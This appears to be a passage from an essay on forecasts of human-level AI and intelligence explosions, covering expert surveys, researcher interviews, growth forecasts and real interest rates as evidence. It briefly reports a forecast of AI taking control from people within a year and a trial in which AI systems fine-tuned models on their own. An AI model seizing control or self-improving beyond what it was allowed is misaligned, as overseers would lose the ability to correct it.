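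Other people also brought their dates forward after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, which was lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He thought many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace. He also reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, possibly with AI taking control from people within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. Christiano had long argued that AI research would speed up gradually, but that is compatible with very rapid progress soon if the acceleration is already close to its steepest part.

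Ramez Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the tasks AI could handle in real research were much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

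Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures, while METR's estimate of faster progress covers only Anthropic. Both findings could be right if AI is improving quickly at tasks with clear answers and slowly at messier ones. In that case, the date of an intelligence explosion depends on how much of AI research consists of messy tasks.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious than the AI Futures Project. They report that in some tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI automates research projects that take people months. They think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years, but they don't predict it.

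### The record of earlier forecasts

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet because their dates haven't passed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey that the two ran in 2012 and 2013, one of those Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Its respondents gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022 and an even chance by 2040. It didn't arrive by 2022, as anyone who gave it a 10 percent chance would have expected.

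Changes in the forecasts are more informative. The date by which AI Impacts' respondents gave human-level AI an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Over eight years, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If the forecasts had been right on average, the date should have moved back about as often as forward, but all three revisions made it earlier. Most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

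Sarma and colleagues describe a finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The forecast in the 2024 survey falls in that range, but those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys don't. If the distance were constant, the forecast date would also have moved eight years later between 2016 and 2024, but it moved 19 years earlier.

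Broad groups of forecasters have also underestimated specific AI achievements. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave about 9 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own. All ten systems in the 2026 *RSI Arena* trial did something very similar.

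People who run AI companies have tended to err in the other direction. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's late-2024 prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. That did not happen, by any definition that requires general ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which can't be judged yet.

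A forecaster who was wrong about a mathematics competition isn't necessarily as wrong about the automation of all work. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can score the answers, so forecasters could reasonably revise their dates for those tasks much more than their dates for human-level AI.

Low response rates are a separate problem. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which covers the 2023 round, one reader objected that 15 percent had replied and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Grace's team had compared groups of researchers and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely, but the comparison can't detect differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents that are unrelated to those groups.

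### What researchers expect afterwards

AI Impacts also asks what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, the median answer was a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for instance by a factor of ten, within two years, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. The two-year median was also 20 percent in 2016.

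An 80 percent chance spread evenly over thirty years would put about 5 percent in the first two. The respondents' 20 percent therefore suggests that they thought an explosion much more likely in those two years than in an average later two-year period, though they still placed most of the probability later. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave similar answers about superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance within two years of human-level AI and 75 percent within thirty.

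These answers support the claim that human-level AI would be enough to transform technology eventually. They give weaker support to the claim that the change would be fast. They also concern the pace of invention rather than output, and an economy that invented ten times as fast could still need years to build what it had invented.

Another survey question describes an intelligence explosion more directly. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks respondents how likely it is that this argument is broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI speed up further improvements, and within five years technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast. In 2016, 29 percent chose "likely" or "quite likely", 21 percent "about even" and 50 percent one of the two lower answers. Opinion was similarly divided in 2023.

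The question starts with AI doing nearly all research, so someone could accept the argument and still doubt that anything dramatic would happen sooner. The survey has no question about what weaker AI could start.

Interviews from August and September 2025 address that question more directly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses and nonprofits. Ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven because they had written about automating AI research or similar subjects, so the group had probably thought about the question more than most researchers.

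Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI gets better at coding, becomes a more independent collaborator and eventually does AI research by itself. They therefore expected AI to speed up research before automating it. One expected tools that would let him write code five times as fast, but thought human oversight would still limit the research.

The participants disagreed about what would follow. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 of the interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from existing methods, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. One researcher at a leading company thought the idea of a sudden event was mistaken, because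 the change had already begun and would be gradual.

Fifteen participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often thought having ideas would be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is recognising a good idea, since AI can already produce many ideas. AI agents showed the same weakness a year later when they tried to answer open-ended research questions.

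The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much their colleagues use them, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on AI succeeding. Researchers in both groups said their colleagues mostly agreed with them. With only seven researchers in one group and nine in the other, a few different volunteers could have changed the pattern.

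A small poll in October 2026 found that some researchers think the process has already started. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll by Cybernews, gives the views of 103 researchers:

| | Exists already | Within two years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 22.3% | 24.3% | 3.9% |
| AI that recursively improves itself | 26.2% | 21.4% | 2.9% |

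Slightly more of the researchers polled thought that self-improving AI existed than thought that AGI did, but the difference was only four people. The poll defined self-improvement as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can continue the process with little human help. "Contributing" could cover anything from speeding up a piece of training code to full automation, so the result is weak evidence that researchers expect takeoff to begin before human-level AI.

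### Forecasts of economic growth

Forecasters expect much less growth than their forecasts of AI would suggest. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 75 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI existed. The same group gave only about a 3 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before then, a rate that would double the economy in five years if sustained.

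Most of these superforecasters must have expected AGI to arrive without such growth. They may have expected bottlenecks, regulation or a moderate acceleration to perhaps 6 or 8 percent. They made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT and predicted AI's progress in mathematics poorly, but here they doubted AI's economic effect.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest well-known estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied two numbers:

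1. About 20 percent of work in the US economy is exposed to AI, and it would be profitable to use AI for roughly 23 percent of that within ten years. AI therefore affects 4.6 percent of the economy's work.
2. AI reduces the cost of that work by an average of about 14 percent.

Multiplying the two numbers gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percent a year. The calculation is sound for AI that helps with a fixed set of tasks, and the result is small because the set is small. It can't be used to predict what would happen if AI could do nearly all intellectual work. If the first number were 50 percent and the second 80 percent, the same multiplication would give 40 percent, but that would still leave out any effect of AI on research.

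The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects wider use of AI than that. Portfolio reports that its experts thought generative AI could assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10 percent. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. They also found that disagreement among experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, which a single median doesn't show.

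Alexander uses "diffusion gap" to mean the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives an even chance that the gap lasts less than ten years. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them, and that AI has so far spread faster. His median forecast for AI that capable is 2034, so a ten-year gap would put its widespread use around 2044. He also gives a 25 percent chance that the gap lasts less than three years, partly because very capable AI might help organisations adopt it.

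### The chance of a new growth mode this century

Forecasts of human-level AI and beliefs about its effects can be combined:

chance of a new growth mode = (chance of human-level AI × chance that it brings one) + chance of reaching one another way

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides the first number, 80 percent. The others below are illustrations, not forecasts by the panel or anybody else.

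| | Low illustration | High illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| If it does, it brings a new growth mode before 2100 | 10% | 70% |
| New growth mode through human-level AI | 8% | 56% |
| New growth mode reached another way | 1% | 5% |
| Total | 9% | 61% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the second row. If human-level AI were certain to arrive, the total would rise by only 2 percentage points in the low case and 14 in the high case. To estimate how likely a new growth mode is, studying bottlenecks and adoption would therefore help more than a better forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

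The arrival date still has some effect, because AI that arrived in 2095 would have five years to change the growth rate before the century ended, while AI that arrived in 2040 would have sixty. A later expected arrival therefore implies a lower number in the second row.

The second number also depends on how AGI is defined. The panel's AGI could be too expensive to replace many workers, and it doesn't have to do physical work. Both are reasons for a lower second number than for AI that is as cheap as people. The superforecasters' answers from 2022 imply 4 percent (3 percent divided by 75 percent), which is even lower than the low illustration. But their threshold of 15 percent a year would exclude a new growth mode in which the economy grew steadily at 10 percent.

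The last part of the formula includes any new mode that AI starts before it reaches human level. Suppose that automating a fifth of all work sets off rapid growth in 2035 and that human-level AI follows in 2040. That growth belongs in "another way", because AI caused it before reaching human level. Someone persuaded that takeoff can begin early should move some probability from the first part to the last, which may hardly change the total. Adding the early takeoff without reducing the first part would count the same growth twice.

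### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money when they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to bring very rapid growth. Halperin also worked on the growth model with the 13 percent threshold.

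The argument starts from how people save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in fifteen years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people think this way, lenders become scarce and interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. A standard equation for this is

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, not the returns to research effort, and g is expected growth in consumption per person. ρ measures how much people prefer to consume sooner, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives an interest rate of 31 percent.

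Businesses would also push rates up by borrowing to build machines. An expectation of disaster would raise rates too, because people who don't expect to be alive in 2040 have no reason to save for it. High rates couldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or disaster, but low rates would be evidence that they expected neither. Chow and his colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices because rapid growth could move share prices either way. It would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what future profits are worth today. Chow's team also found that real rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth.

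At the end of 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2 percent a year over ten years and about 2.6 percent over thirty. Those rates are ordinary, since the ten-year rate was also around 2 percent in the mid-2000s and about 4 percent in early 2000.

The strength of this evidence depends on how confident investors would have to be before rates moved. Suppose a bond pays out in T years, and there is a chance p that AI will by then have made people so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. The bond's price today is then about 1 − p times its normal price, and its yearly rate rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

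| Chance of such a change before the bond pays out | Rise in the ten-year rate | Rise in the thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

If investors had seen a 50 percent chance of a transformation by 2035, the ten-year rate should have been near 7 percent or more. It was 2 percent, and even if AI accounted for all of that, the implied chance would be only about 18 percent. The thirty-year rate is much less informative. If AI accounted for all of its 2.6 percent, the implied chance of a transformation by 2055 would be over 50 percent, but nobody knows how much of the rate is due to AI. Interest rates are therefore evidence that investors do not share the AI Futures Project's expectations, but they are compatible with a considerable chance of explosive growth by the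 middle of the century.

These interest rates also predate most of the rise in AI-led research at Anthropic and METR's report on it. A later increase in rates would be hard to attribute to AI, since government borrowing, central banks and an ageing population also affect them.

The most common objection is that investors may not have thought about explosive growth. Many of them would have to take it seriously before rates moved, because the market for government debt is far too large for a few investors to shift. Those who bet on higher rates may also have to wait years. Chow and his colleagues answer that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen well before AI transforms the economy. Even so, few fund managers can keep a losing position for a decade.

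Another objection is that the equation uses the consumption people expect for themselves, not total output. A worker who expects AI to take her job has a reason to save more, and more saving pushes interest rates down. If machines earned nearly all income and a small number of people owned them, output could grow explosively while most savers were preparing for hard times.

An extra dollar might also be worth more to richer people than the equation implies. With γ at 1, a person who becomes ten times richer values an extra dollar a tenth as much. This may be true if people can only buy more of the same food and clothing. But if AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, even a very rich person could have good uses for another dollar, and people might save for the 2040s because they expected there to be more worth buying then.
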